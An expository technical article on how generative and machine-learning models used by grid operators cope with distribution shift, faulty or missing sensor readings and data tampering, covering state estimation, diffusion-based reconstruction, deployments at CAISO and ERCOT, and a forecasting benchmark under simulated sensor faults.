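# Robustness of generative AI in power systems to unfamiliar conditions, faulty sensors and adversarial inputs

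## Generative models in the grid and how their inputs go wrong

A generative model learns a probability distribution from data and produces samples from it, such as load curves, weather maps, missing meter readings or text. Electric utilities and grid operators have begun to use or test such models to forecast demand, produce plausible weather for planning studies, fill gaps in measurements and advise control-room staff. Operators must balance supply and demand from moment to moment, and a mistake can damage equipment or black out a region. Historical data are scarcest for the conditions in which good advice would be most valuable, such as extreme cold or the loss of several lines at once. A model's robustness is, roughly, how well it performs when its inputs differ from those it learned from.

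### The grid and its measurements

In an electrical network, lines and transformers connect nodes called buses, where loads and generators attach. Power that enters at one bus spreads over every available path to the buses that draw it, in proportions that depend on the electrical properties of the lines, so operators cannot send it along a chosen route. The power flow calculation uses the power injected and drawn at each bus to find the voltage at every bus and the flow on every line. In a common linear approximation, the flow from bus i to bus j is bᵢⱼ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θ is the phase angle of the alternating voltage at a bus and bᵢⱼ is a constant of the line.

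Voltages have to stay within a narrow band, and each line has a rating, above which the conductor overheats, sags and may fail. The N-1 rule also requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 70 MW each. Both are within their ratings, but the operator is already breaking the rule, because if one line fails the other has to carry all 140 MW. Control rooms look for such cases with contingency analysis, which repeats the power-flow calculation with each element removed in turn. The analysis starts from an estimate of the grid's current state, so it will be wrong if that estimate is wrong.

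Data on the state of the grid comes from instruments. At a substation, a transformer scales a voltage or current down to a small signal, and a remote terminal unit turns the signal into a number. The supervisory control and data acquisition system (SCADA) gathers these numbers every few seconds and sends them to the control room. It also carries commands back to the equipment. Customers' smart meters report over a separate network, the advanced metering infrastructure, usually later and less often. Utilities archive much of this data, and developers use the archives to train models. A faulty instrument can therefore affect a model both during training and in use.

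### State estimation and the bad-data test

Readings never agree perfectly. Instruments have errors, messages arrive at slightly different times, and some do not arrive. State estimation reconciles them by calculating the most likely voltages across the grid from redundant, noisy measurements. Put the m measurements into a vector z and the n unknown voltages and angles into a vector x, the state. Let the matrix H convert any state into the measurements it would produce, so that z = Hx + e, where e is measurement error. The estimate x̂ is the state that minimises

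J(x) = (z − Hx)ᵀW(z − Hx).

W is a diagonal matrix of weights, each equal to one over the error variance of an instrument, so a precise meter counts for more than a poor one. Provided the measurements suffice to pin down the whole state, the minimum lies at x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz. (With the full alternating-current equations a nonlinear function takes the place of Hx, and the software solves a series of linear versions until the answer settles.)

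The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the part of the measurements that the estimated state does not explain. Bad-data detection uses this residual, usually in the two stages that *Power System Anomaly Detection and Classification Utilizing WLS-EKF State Estimation* (2022) describes. The first stage tests J(x̂), which follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom if the errors are Gaussian. A value above a chosen threshold suggests that the measurements contain bad data. The operator sets the confidence level, as *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) points out, and so trades missed errors against false alarms. The second stage divides each residual by its standard deviation and flags the measurement with the largest result, if that exceeds 3. The software then removes that measurement and repeats the estimation until no more measurements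 fail the test. Instead of removing the measurement, the software can subtract the estimated error and keep the corrected value, as *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes.

For example, three meters, each with a standard deviation of 2 MW, measure the same flow and read 100, 101 and 130 MW. The estimate is their mean, 110.3 MW, and J is about 145, well above the 95% threshold of 6.0 for two degrees of freedom. The normalised residuals are about 6.3, 5.7 and 12.0 in size. All three exceed the cutoff of 3 because the bad reading pulls the estimate away from the good ones, but the third is the largest, so that reading is removed. The new estimate is 100.5 MW, and the remaining two readings pass the test easily.

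The same case shows the test's weaknesses. With a single meter there would be nothing to compare, and the residual would be zero whatever the meter reported. If two meters had wrongly agreed on 130 MW, the procedure would have thrown out the correct reading of 100 MW. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) notes that the test assumes bad measurements have large residuals. False readings coordinated to fit H have small residuals, so they pass. A high J may also mean that the measurements are fine but the network model is out of date, for example because a breaker recorded as closed is in fact open. The open-source grid software described in *pandapower* (2017) uses the chi-squared test to detect both bad measurements and errors in the network model.

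A generative model benefits from the test if it takes in the estimated state, because the test has already filtered the readings used to compute that state. Models that take in raw SCADA values don't get this protection, and models that use smart-meter readings usually don't either.

### The kinds of model

The models differ considerably in their inputs and outputs. Those in the last two rows of the table are not generative, but much of the evidence on robustness in grids concerns them.

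| Model | Input | Output | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario generator | Random noise, often with a condition such as the season or a forecast | Many possible load, wind or weather series | Planning studies, sizing of reserves |
| Measurement reconstruction | Readings with gaps | Plausible values for the gaps | Monitoring and state estimation |
| Time-series foundation model | The recent history of a series | A forecast, often with a range | Demand, renewable output, spare capacity |
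| Language-model adviser | A question, procedures, grid data | Text, perhaps with a suggested action | Outage review, alarms, procedures |
| Language-model agent | A task and a set of software tools | Tool calls, study results, proposed actions | Grid studies, fault diagnosis |
| Surrogate model | A grid condition | One estimate of a physical result | Fast screening of many cases |
| Classifier | Measurements | A label, such as "fault" or "normal" | Detection of faults and attacks |

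Scenario generators come in four main families. A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses two neural networks that work against each other: a generator produces samples, and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real data, as described in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) from ERCOT (the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, which manages about 90% of the state's load). A variational autoencoder compresses each example into a distribution over a few hidden variables and trains a decoder to turn draws from that distribution back into realistic data. A normalising flow turns simple noise into data through a chain of reversible transformations, so it can calculate an exact probability density for any load curve, which a GAN cannot do. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce a sample.

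Any of these model families can reconstruct missing measurements by conditioning on the readings that did arrive. The reconstructed values are plausible estimates, but they are easy to mistake for observations once both are stored in the same database. A time-series foundation model is a large forecasting model pretrained on many kinds of series. A utility can apply it to its own data with little or no further training, which is attractive where local history is short, but the utility may know little about what the pretraining data covered.

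Language models work on a different principle from the engineering software around them. They assign a probability to a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time,

p(w₁, …, w_T) = ∏ₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

and training raises the probability of the text in a large corpus. Nothing in this objective refers to power-flow equations or line ratings. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, draw the practical consequence: a language model can write a fluent dispatch report for a schedule that breaks physical limits, and a reader cannot tell a correct figure from an invented one by the way it is written. Their remedy is to leave the arithmetic to a trusted solver and let the model plan, call tools and explain. An adviser stops at text for a human to read. An agent can call tools and propose or take actions, so its errors can travel further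 before anyone looks.

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), since renamed the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), produced an early design for an AI adviser to grid operators. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes an eleven-step workflow. The operator asks a question while SCADA readings, the state estimate and contingency analysis results stream in. The language model drafts suggestions, which the operator does not yet see. A network twin, a software model of the current grid, simulates the drafts, and only the workable ones go forward. The operator can add a complication, such as a communication equipment failure, and the system simulates again, discards suggestions that would cause serious disruption and displays the rest. The operator then decides; eGridGPT cannot carry out its own suggestions. The training plan begins with general power engineering,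 moves on to standards and control-room procedures, and ends with the individual utility's records. The base models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, can run without access to a public network.

The evidence in the report is much narrower than the design. Choi and colleagues had a small language model match equipment names between the real-time model of a grid and the separate model that planners use. The matching took about a minute, against several weeks by hand, and for one system event the converted planning model gave flows and frequencies close to those of the real-time model. This is useful for clerical work, but it doesn't test the design's advice to an operator in trouble. The network twin also presumably starts from the same measurements as the language model, so a false reading could spoil both the suggestion and the simulation meant to check it.

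Surrogate models and classifiers need to be treated separately from generative models. A surrogate is a neural network that imitates a slower physical calculation, so each input has one right answer against which to measure the error directly. A classifier's errors can be counted as wrong labels. A generative model that produces a spread of possible outcomes has more ways to fail. Every sample may look reasonable while the spread as a whole is too narrow or leaves out the rare case that a planner needed. All these models are trained neural networks and therefore share some weaknesses, so a failure in a surrogate or a classifier is a good reason to look for the same failure in a generative model, though the size of the effect may well differ.

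### What operators run in 2026

Conventional machine learning reached the control room first. By August 2025, ERCOT was using tools to forecast the charge of its system's batteries and the demand of large flexible loads up to a week ahead. The tools average the results of several methods, mostly based on decision trees, and a recurrent neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. None of these tools is generative in the sense used here. ERCOT listed language models only as a potential use, and it named poor data as a leading obstacle because much of the data its applications accumulate is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access.

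The clearest case of generative AI in daily operation is at the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid and, as a reliability coordinator, oversees much of the western United States. Generator and line owners must ask before they take equipment out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that more than 500 new generation requests and 200 new transmission requests arrive each day and take about 40 hours of analysts' time. A set of language-model agents now examines over 500 next-day requests each night in under eight minutes, flags anomalies and answers questions about procedures with citations. Reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive of OATI, which built the system, and the published results cover time saved but not how often the agents miss a dangerous request.

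CAISO's accounts show how recent the step was. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, described the tool as a prototype that would ground its answers in past requests and procedures and offer only advisory suggestions. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* still described a pilot. One project participant told Latitude Media, for *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, that "we're not really doing predictions here", which seems fair, since the system mostly reads, compares and summarises records. CAISO is also exploring time-series foundation models to forecast spare capacity across its western footprint, but Khuhro says that work is at an early stage, with classical methods as the benchmark.

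Several systems are being demonstrated or tested. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, showed two of them in March 2026. The slides for EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) describe aLLarMa, an assistant that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and, in its latest version, suggests basic actions. EPRI claims in the slides that aLLarMa's guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" (invented answers), but gives no error rates there. The other system, Raphson, uses groups of agents for planning and protection studies after an engineer has approved the scope. Its agents also store lessons from one session for use in the next, which could save a lot of repeated effort but might also preserve a wrong lesson. EPRI's design includes a check for new memories that contradict old ones.

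Most of the rest is research. NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* lists work on foundation models that learn from power-flow snapshots, on surrogates and on planning agents. NLR also offers Sup3r, a generative tool that turns coarse weather and climate data into high-resolution datasets for planning studies. Khuhro reports that researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have found that language models make up data classes. Their design therefore gives agents access to grid data organised under a standard vocabulary, and has them call conventional power-flow solvers for the calculations. Rojas and colleagues report that one of their agents repaired 17 of 39 cases in which the loss of an element led to violations, an improvement over using text alone. More such work is coming, since the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools for grid operations and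 real-time operator support, as Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

Utilities commonly use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, finds that outputs that are uneven or that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did. A utility that cannot recover a model's inputs will struggle to tell whether a bad output came from a faulty sensor, an unfamiliar situation or an intruder.

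None of these accounts describes a generative model that operates a breaker or a generator on its own. For now, harm is therefore most likely when a person acts on bad advice or relies on a bad study. This also means that field evidence about failures is scarce, and that most of what researchers know about robustness comes from simulations and test networks.

### Robustness and three kinds of input change

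Robustness means a bounded loss of performance over a stated set of input changes. Let L(u) be a model's loss on input u, for instance its forecast error or the share of its suggestions that would break a line limit, and let Δ(u) be the set of altered inputs under consideration. The model is robust over Δ with bound ε if

L(u′) − L(u) ≤ ε for every u′ in Δ(u).

When a change affects the whole data stream rather than single inputs, robustness means that the expected loss rises by at most ε for any distribution in a stated family around the training distribution. In both cases, a claim of robustness is incomplete without the measure, the set and the bound. For example, a forecasting model may be robust to missing data, in that its error grows by at most one percentage point when any 5% of meters stop reporting, but still make large errors when one meter reports a false value.

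Distribution shift, one of three kinds of change that recur in grids, is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, if a town replaces its gas boilers with heat pumps after the training period, evening demand in the first severe cold spell can climb far above anything in the historical data. Every meter is correct, but the relation between temperature and demand that the model learned no longer holds.

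Sensor faults and other errors can make the data wrong even when the grid is behaving normally. When ERCOT investigated anomalous prices in its market, it traced most of them to erroneous input data for the program that dispatches generators and sets real-time prices. Some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The program is a conventional optimiser with no generative model, but a generative forecaster using the same inputs would have had the same problem.

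Manipulation is deliberate tampering with a model's inputs. In false data injection, an intruder with access to telemetry might lower the reported flow on an overloaded line, along with the readings around it, so that the line appears to be within its rating to the operator and any model using the data. The equivalent for a language model is prompt injection, text placed in its input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions.

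The distinction matters for defence. A residual test has a fair chance of catching a single broken meter, but it will correctly pass the readings from the cold spell because they obey the physics. Faults occur without regard to the model, so the average damage over plausible faults is a reasonable measure of their effect. An average over random errors is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker, who looks for the most damaging change within reach. Text is harder still to screen. No matrix H relates an outage note or an operating procedure to the state of the grid, so there is no residual to compute.

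These causes can occur together. An ice storm can push demand beyond the range of the training data, bring down lines and knock out sensors at the same time. A model that works under each of these conditions alone may still fail when they are combined.

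## Noisy, missing and faulty sensor readings

An instrument can go wrong in several ways, and one equation covers most of them. If x is the true value, the reading at time t is

yₜ = a·xₜ₋τ + bₜ + eₜ,

where a is the instrument's gain (1 if it is healthy), τ is a delay, b is an offset and e is random noise. Averaging helps only with e. The mean of N readings with independent noise of standard deviation σ has a standard deviation of σ/√N, so 100 readings cut the noise to a tenth. A meter that reads 3 MW too high will still read 3 MW too high after any number of readings.

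| Fault | Change in the model's input | Effect of averaging over time |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Values scatter around the truth | Shrinks the error, but also blurs fast events |
| Constant bias | Every value is off by the same amount | None |
| Slow drift | The offset grows over weeks or months | None |
| Stuck value | An old reading repeats while the grid moves on | None |
| Gap | Values are absent, or a filler stands in for them | Bridges short gaps, but cannot restore an event inside one |
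| Delay | Correct values arrive under the wrong time | Little: a rising load still reads low |
| Clock error | Timestamps are wrong, and sometimes the values too | None if the clock is off by a steady amount |

Clock errors matter most for phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record the size and phase angle of a voltage or current many times a second and stamp each record, or synchrophasor, with a precise time. A clock error of Δt seconds shifts the angle by 360·f·Δt degrees, where f is the grid frequency, so at 60 Hz an error of one millisecond shifts it by 21.6 degrees. Because the flow on a line depends on the difference between the angles at its two ends, this shift looks like a large power flow that does not exist.

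Gaps in PMU data are common. *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning for Missing PMU Data* (2025) reports that roughly 10% to 30% of PMU measurements in daily operation at China Southern Power Grid are anomalous or missing. *PMU Data Feature Considerations for Realistic, Synthetic Data Generation* (2019) examined a 30-minute record in which 47 PMUs, or 38% of the total, had at least one missing value. Some systems fill gaps with 9999 or −9999, and if preprocessing doesn't remove these values, a model will process them as voltage readings. The 2019 paper measures both the share of samples lost and the longest unbroken gap. Both measures matter because a 2% loss over half an hour could be scattered samples that are easy to interpolate or a single 36-second gap.

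Many experiments use the easier kind of data loss, in which samples go missing independently. For example, *Dynamic State Estimation from Sparse PMUs via Physics-Informed Graph Neural Operators* (2026) drops samples independently at each machine and leaves out clock jitter, communication delay and records that arrive out of order. In practice, one failed communication link can cut off many sensors at once. *Communication Network-Aware Missing Data Recovery for Enhanced Distribution Grid Visibility* (2026) therefore proposes grouping sensors that have behaved alike in the past and routing their data so that no link failure cuts off a whole group.

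### Generating the missing values

Older methods for recovering missing readings rely on nearby instruments' readings changing together. In a table with one row per instrument and one column per moment, a few underlying patterns explain most of the values, so an algorithm can look for the simplest table consistent with the readings that arrived. A generative model replaces this assumption of simplicity with a probability distribution p(x) over whole grid states, learned from historical data.

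Let x hold all the quantities of interest and let y = Ax + e be the readings that arrived. The matrix A picks out the working instruments, and the noise e is Gaussian with covariance R. By Bayes' theorem,

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x),

and each sample from p(x | y) is one complete grid state that fits both the readings and the historical pattern.

A diffusion model learns p(x) indirectly. Developers add noise to real grid states and train a network to remove it, which amounts to learning the score, the gradient of the log density. The score gives the direction in which a noisy state xₜ becomes more plausible. To sample with readings in hand, the sampler needs the conditional score, which splits in two:

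∇ log pₜ(xₜ | y) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log pₜ(y | xₜ).

The prior term, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), comes from the trained network and doesn't depend on today's readings. It pulls the sample towards states like those in the training data, such as states where neighbouring rooftops produce solar power together. The measurement term, ∇ log pₜ(y | xₜ), pulls the sample towards states that would have produced today's readings. For a noise-free state x, it equals AᵀR⁻¹(y − Ax), the mismatch between the readings and the state, weighted as in conventional state estimation.

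The measurement term is the difficult one, as *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains. The readings describe a clean state, but midway through the process the sampler holds a noisy one, and an exact calculation would average over every clean state that could lie behind it. A popular shortcut uses only the network's single best guess of the clean state. The sampler then works as follows:

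1. Start from random noise.
2. Use the network to estimate the clean state.
3. Compare that estimate with the readings and correct it.
4. Move to a slightly lower noise level, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Restarting from different noise gives another sample. Developers can instead train a network that takes the readings as an input, one of two approaches that *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes. This avoids the shortcut, but the network then usually works only with the set of meters it was trained on. If the measurements are used only during sampling, a failed meter only removes a row from the measurement matrix A.

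With few sensors, the measurement term constrains only a small part of the state, as *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations* (2026) points out for simulated wave fields, so the estimate of the rest comes from the prior.

### How well reconstruction works

*Bayesian Distribution System State Estimation with Flow Matching* (Lin, Palensky and Vergara, 2026) tested the approach on local distribution feeders, where real-time meters are scarce. The model uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to learn how the power drawn at all substations on a feeder varies jointly. Its error was measured by the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a whole set of samples with the truth. On a 33-bus test feeder, where it inferred 64 unknowns from five readings, its error in active power was 6.42 kW per substation, against 8.27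 kW for weighted least squares and 6.94 kW for a Gaussian prior that included the correlations between substations. On a 240-bus feeder in Iowa, with nine readings for 386 unknowns, the errors were 1.13, 1.30 and 1.22 kW, in the same order. Most of the gain over least squares on the smaller feeder came from modelling the correlations, which doesn't require a neural network.

At a much larger scale, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone*, corrected data on generation, load and cross-border flows for up to 35 European market zones. The published figures contain errors, so they had no clean data to train on. Their procedure alternates between drawing plausible true states under the current model and retraining the model on those draws. When they hid the generation figures of six zones in the largest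 system (84 of 651 values), the error on the hidden values was 1,035 MW, compared with 1,255 MW for a Gaussian prior and 5,615 MW for constrained least squares. The comparison with least squares somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. All the methods recovered each zone's total generation to within 360 to 610 MW, because energy must balance, and least squares failed only at dividing the total among fuels, about which it has no information.

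Both experiments used simulated measurements, because the true state behind real measurements is unknown, and both used independent Gaussian noise. Neither tested a stuck or drifting meter. Pirlet and colleagues acknowledge that real operators' data contain steady biases, which their procedure cannot remove. If a zone has always under-reported its solar output, the model will learn the lower figure as normal.

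The figures for synchrophasors are older or less complete. *A Model-Agnostic Method for PMU Data Recovery Using Optimal Singular Value Thresholding* (2021), which uses no generative model, reports reasonable accuracy with half the readings missing and 2% noise. The survey *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) cites a related method that worked with up to 30% missing, but adds that many such methods do poorly when consecutive readings are lost. In *Detection and Imputation based Two-Stage Denoising Diffusion Power System Measurement Recovery*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2023) use one diffusion model to find and correct bad readings and another to fill gaps. They consider scattered gaps and the loss of whole channels, but assume that data loss and deliberate falsification never happen together. *Deep Generative Model-Aided Power System Dynamic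 State Estimation and Reconstruction* (2025) applies a diffusion model to 39-bus and 140-bus systems and adds a small module that adjusts the model to unfamiliar data.

### Reconstructions that hide a disturbance

The prior makes reconstruction possible, but it also pulls every reconstruction towards normal operation. Suppose the voltage at a bus, as a fraction of its nominal value, averages 1.00 in the training data with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the meter's error has the same standard deviation. A disturbance lowers the voltage to 0.90, and the meter correctly reports 0.90. If the prior and the meter's error are both Gaussian, the reconstructed samples centre on 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.007. On average they show only half of the dip, and about 95% of them lie between 0.936 and 0.964. If the meter's reading is missing and no other reading reflects the dip, the samples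 centre on 1.00 and the operator sees no sign of the disturbance.

A diffusion model trained on many voltage dips would do better than this Gaussian. But serious disturbances are rare in historical records, and developers sometimes remove them as bad data. Readings are also harder to recover during a disturbance. Pei and colleagues note that one earlier method, which assumes the grid changes slowly, makes large errors when voltages fluctuate sharply. Another method, cited in the work on communication routing, uses separate strategies for calm periods and disturbances.

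Missing readings can also be evidence about the state of the grid. Smart meters on a street may stop reporting because the street has lost power. A model that treats gaps as random will fill in the usual evening load, when the actual load is zero. To avoid this error, the measurement term would have to include p(gap | x), the probability of a gap in each state x. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Pirlet and colleagues model this probability.

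The Iowa results show that an estimator with a low average error can still miss most rare events. Lin and colleagues' estimator had the lowest voltage and current errors of the methods compared, yet it gave a probability of 50% or more to only 16.9% of the 1,648 line overloads in the test. The figures for the two best alternatives were 18.8% and 21.4%, so sparse metering is probably the main cause of the missed overloads. On the 33-bus feeder, where the meters were better placed for detection, the same approach caught 91.8% of voltage violations and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of normal cases.

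Drawing several reconstructions instead of one shows which quantities the readings leave uncertain. In one case on the 33-bus feeder, 90% of the samples for one substation spanned 221 kW before any reading. A single power reading at the head of the feeder cut that range to 75 kW, and adding more meters changed it little. An operator could use this comparison to decide where a new meter is worth the money.

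The spread of the samples is less useful against faults, since every sample relies on the same prior, readings and assumed noise. If a meter reads 5% high, all the samples shift together and may cluster tightly around a wrong answer. When Lin and colleagues treated noisy voltage readings as exact, the error rose to between 2.1 and 6.6 times that of the correlated Gaussian. The intervals also became too narrow. On the 33-bus feeder, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value only 63–71% of the time. Pirlet and colleagues found that their diffusion model lost its advantage when they understated the noise but suffered little when they overstated it, so it seems wise to assume more noise when in doubt. The sampler also adds error. According to *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics* (2025), no algorithm for drawing from p(x | y) is efficient and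 robust in general.

The raw readings are therefore worth keeping beside the reconstruction. In the voltage example, the reading lies 0.10 from the prior mean, about seven times the expected standard deviation of 0.014. A simple test would flag this conflict, but only if the raw reading is still available. The test wouldn't show whether the meter was broken or the voltage had really dipped.

### A benchmark of forecasters with faulty sensors

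Forecasting models face the same faults in their input histories. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg et al., 2026) compares seven forecasters on four real datasets. Two datasets come from power equipment (SCADA data from a wind turbine and telemetry from an electricity transformer), and the other two cover air quality in Beijing and freeway traffic. Only one of the seven forecasters, Chronos-2, is a time-series foundation model, and it was not trained on these datasets. Another is a seasonal naive method, which repeats past values. The other five are conventional networks trained on each dataset: DLinear (linear), GRU (recurrent), ModernTCN (convolutional), TSMixer (built from simple layers) and PatchTST (a transformer). Every model received 96 hours of history and forecast either one variable for six hours (turbine and air quality) or all variables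 for 96 hours (transformer and traffic).

The benchmark injects eight faults, one at a time, into the history and leaves the target clean. Sizes are in standard deviations of the training data:

- Faults in the values are a constant offset of up to 0.75 (which the benchmark calls "drift"), a loss of amplitude down to a quarter, Gaussian noise of up to 1, and a single spike of up to 7.5.
- Timing faults stretch half of the window by up to five times or compress it by up to ten.
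- A stuck sensor repeats its last value for up to nearly the whole window, and missing data freezes all channels together for up to about half of it.

For each test window the benchmark draws a severity s between 0 and 1 at random. A higher s makes the fault stronger or longer and, except for missing data, spreads it to more channels, up to half of them. The score for model f under fault p is

D_p(f) = MSE_p(f) / MSE_c(f),

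the mean squared error with the fault divided by the error on clean data. The table gives the clean error, the error under each model's worst fault and, in brackets, the ratio of the two.

| Model | Wind turbine | Transformer | Air quality | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 0.389 → 0.514 (1.32) | 0.634 → 0.817 (1.29) | 0.353 → 0.477 (1.35) | 1.270 → 1.537 (1.21) |
| DLinear | 0.340 → 0.428 (1.26) | 0.438 → 0.548 (1.25) | 0.329 → 0.536 (1.63) | 0.684 → 0.806 (1.18) |
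| GRU | 0.346 → 0.368 (1.06) | 0.664 → 0.707 (1.06) | 0.281 → 0.352 (1.25) | 0.726 → 0.932 (1.28) |
| ModernTCN | 0.336 → 0.397 (1.18) | 0.462 → 0.562 (1.22) | 0.301 → 0.452 (1.50) | 0.575 → 0.728 (1.27) |
| TSMixer | 0.353 → 0.443 (1.26) | 0.475 → 0.555 (1.17) | 0.359 → 0.414 (1.15) | 0.631 → 0.814 (1.29) |
| PatchTST | 0.354 → 0.426 (1.20) | 0.431 → 0.566 (1.31) | 0.338 → 0.465 (1.38) | 0.453 → 0.759 (1.68) |
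| Chronos-2 | 0.401 → 0.466 (1.16) | 0.496 → 0.718 (1.45) | 0.349 → 0.429 (1.23) | 0.602 → 1.150 (1.91) |

No model performs best in every case. On the turbine data, ModernTCN is the most accurate when the data is clean and GRU when it is faulty. GRU also has the lowest ratio on the transformer data, but only because its forecasts there are already poor with clean data. Chronos-2 is less accurate on clean turbine data than a method that repeats the last value. On the transformer and traffic data, its error grows more than any other model's, and a stuck sensor is the worst fault in both cases. Windmann and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2 treats a frozen segment as a calm process, but they did not test this.

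The ratios in the table understate the worst cases because they average over weak and strong faults and, on the transformer, over seven variables. When models in the benchmark forecast only the transformer's oil temperature six hours ahead, the worst fault multiplied every model's error by between 5.6 and 7.5. Errors on clean data were very small in that task, so the same fault caused a larger relative increase.

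A utility that chooses a model by its accuracy on clean data can also pick a fragile one by accident. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST on the air-quality data three times. Its error on clean data ranged only from 0.330 to 0.338, but its worst-fault ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35.

Windmann and colleagues simulate the faults one at a time and say that the scores cannot certify safety, so a bad score is more informative than a good one.

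### Training for faults

An obvious remedy is to train on faulty data. Developers apply a random simulated fault to a clean history and train the model to forecast the true target from it. Windmann and colleagues tested whether this helps with faults that the training did not include. They trained models on seven types of fault, including a growing offset, a rising gain, clipping and short bursts of packet loss, and then scored them on the eight faults above.

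The gains carried over poorly to faults that were not in the training set. Averaged over the five trained networks, the worst-fault ratio on the wind turbine changed by −0.019, +0.043 and −0.052 in three training runs. On the transformer it never changed by more than 0.003. It improved consistently only on the traffic data, by a small amount (0.009 to 0.043). The benchmark doesn't measure the gain on faults that were in the training set, which would presumably be larger. It also didn't apply any of these methods to Chronos-2, so it doesn't show whether they help a foundation model.

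Training on random perturbations did better on the turbine, lowering the ratio by 0.031 to 0.058, and training on worst-case perturbations lowered it by 0.033 to 0.103. Neither had much effect on the transformer. Rescaling each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, a popular technique, raised the average worst-fault ratio on every dataset in every run, possibly because a stuck or biased sensor distorts the mean and standard deviation and so spreads the fault to the whole window.

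A missing-data mask is a second input that marks each value as present (1) or missing (0). During training, developers hide some readings at random, set their mask entries to 0 and score the model on the hidden values. The matrix A plays the same role in conditional generation. Masks keep the model from treating fillers such as 9999 as real readings, but a stuck sensor keeps sending plausible numbers, and its mask stays at 1 unless a separate detector flags it. The benchmark filled gaps with the last valid value and supplied no mask, so it doesn't show how much masks help. A model trained on scattered gaps may still perform poorly when a link failure removes all of a substation's readings.

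Robust loss functions deal with bad values in the training data. Squared error lets a single wild reading dominate, because an error ten times as large counts a hundred times as much. The Huber loss for an error r is

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − δ/2) otherwise,

so beyond the threshold δ the penalty grows only in proportion to the error. Windmann and colleagues tested a related loss whose shape adapts to the data. On the turbine it raised the clean error by 0.040 to 0.047 and the worst-fault error by 0.066 to 0.102. The test was perhaps unfair, since the benchmark put faults into the inputs at test time and not into the training data, where a robust loss does its work. Still, the result is a useful caution. The loss function has no way to tell a broken meter from a record cold spell, and it gives less weight to both.

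## Conditions absent from the training data

Distribution shift takes several forms, all of which can occur while every meter is correct. Let x stand for a model's inputs, such as recent demand, the weather and the date, and y for the quantity it predicts. The training data come from a joint distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x),

and either factor can change.

A record heat wave changes the distribution of inputs, p(x). Even if households respond to heat as they always have, a model fitted on days of up to 40 °C has to extrapolate at 44 °C. If most air conditioners already run nonstop at 40 °C, demand will level off while the model's predictions keep rising.

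Rooftop solar and data centres change p(y | x), the distribution of load given inputs such as the weather and time of day. Rooftop panels meet part of a neighbourhood's demand, so the load on the grid at noon on a sunny day in May can be far lower than on an identical day five years earlier. A data centre adds a large load that barely depends on the weather. The inputs look ordinary in both cases, so an alarm based only on the inputs will not go off.

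An outage changes the network and therefore the equations that link injections to flows. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, a model trained only while both were in service could learn to halve the total flow. After one line opened, it would still predict 70 MW on the other, which would actually carry the full 140 MW.

Conditions can also be missing because they are rare, even when nothing has changed. A weather event with a 5% chance of occurring each year has an 84% chance of being absent from three and a half years of data.

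### Foundation models on unfamiliar series

A utility that applies a time-series foundation model without further training ("zero-shot") always exposes it to some distribution shift, because the model was not trained on the utility's own data. Zero-shot tests therefore measure robustness, but mostly to new series in ordinary conditions.

Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, ran 17,010 experiments on 54 energy datasets in nine categories, from national load to vehicle charging and market prices. The forecasts reached one to three days ahead for most series. The score was the root mean squared error divided by the mean absolute value of the series. Chronos-2, given weather and calendar inputs, had a median error of 0.472 and TiRex-2, another foundation model, 0.474. Two standard methods based on decision trees, XGBoost and random forest, had 0.611 and 0.696, although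 they trained on the full history of each series. (The errors are this high because the collection includes very erratic series, such as single households and balancing power.)

This is a strong result for new series, but the test contains little extreme weather. At 15-minute resolution, the evaluation covers about 47 days of each dataset. Obermeier and colleagues checked a few longer series over a full year and found no notable seasonal effect, but a year is still too short to cover events that happen once in ten years. They also tuned the tree methods on at most the last 5,000 steps before the test, or about 52 days, which may have disadvantaged these methods.

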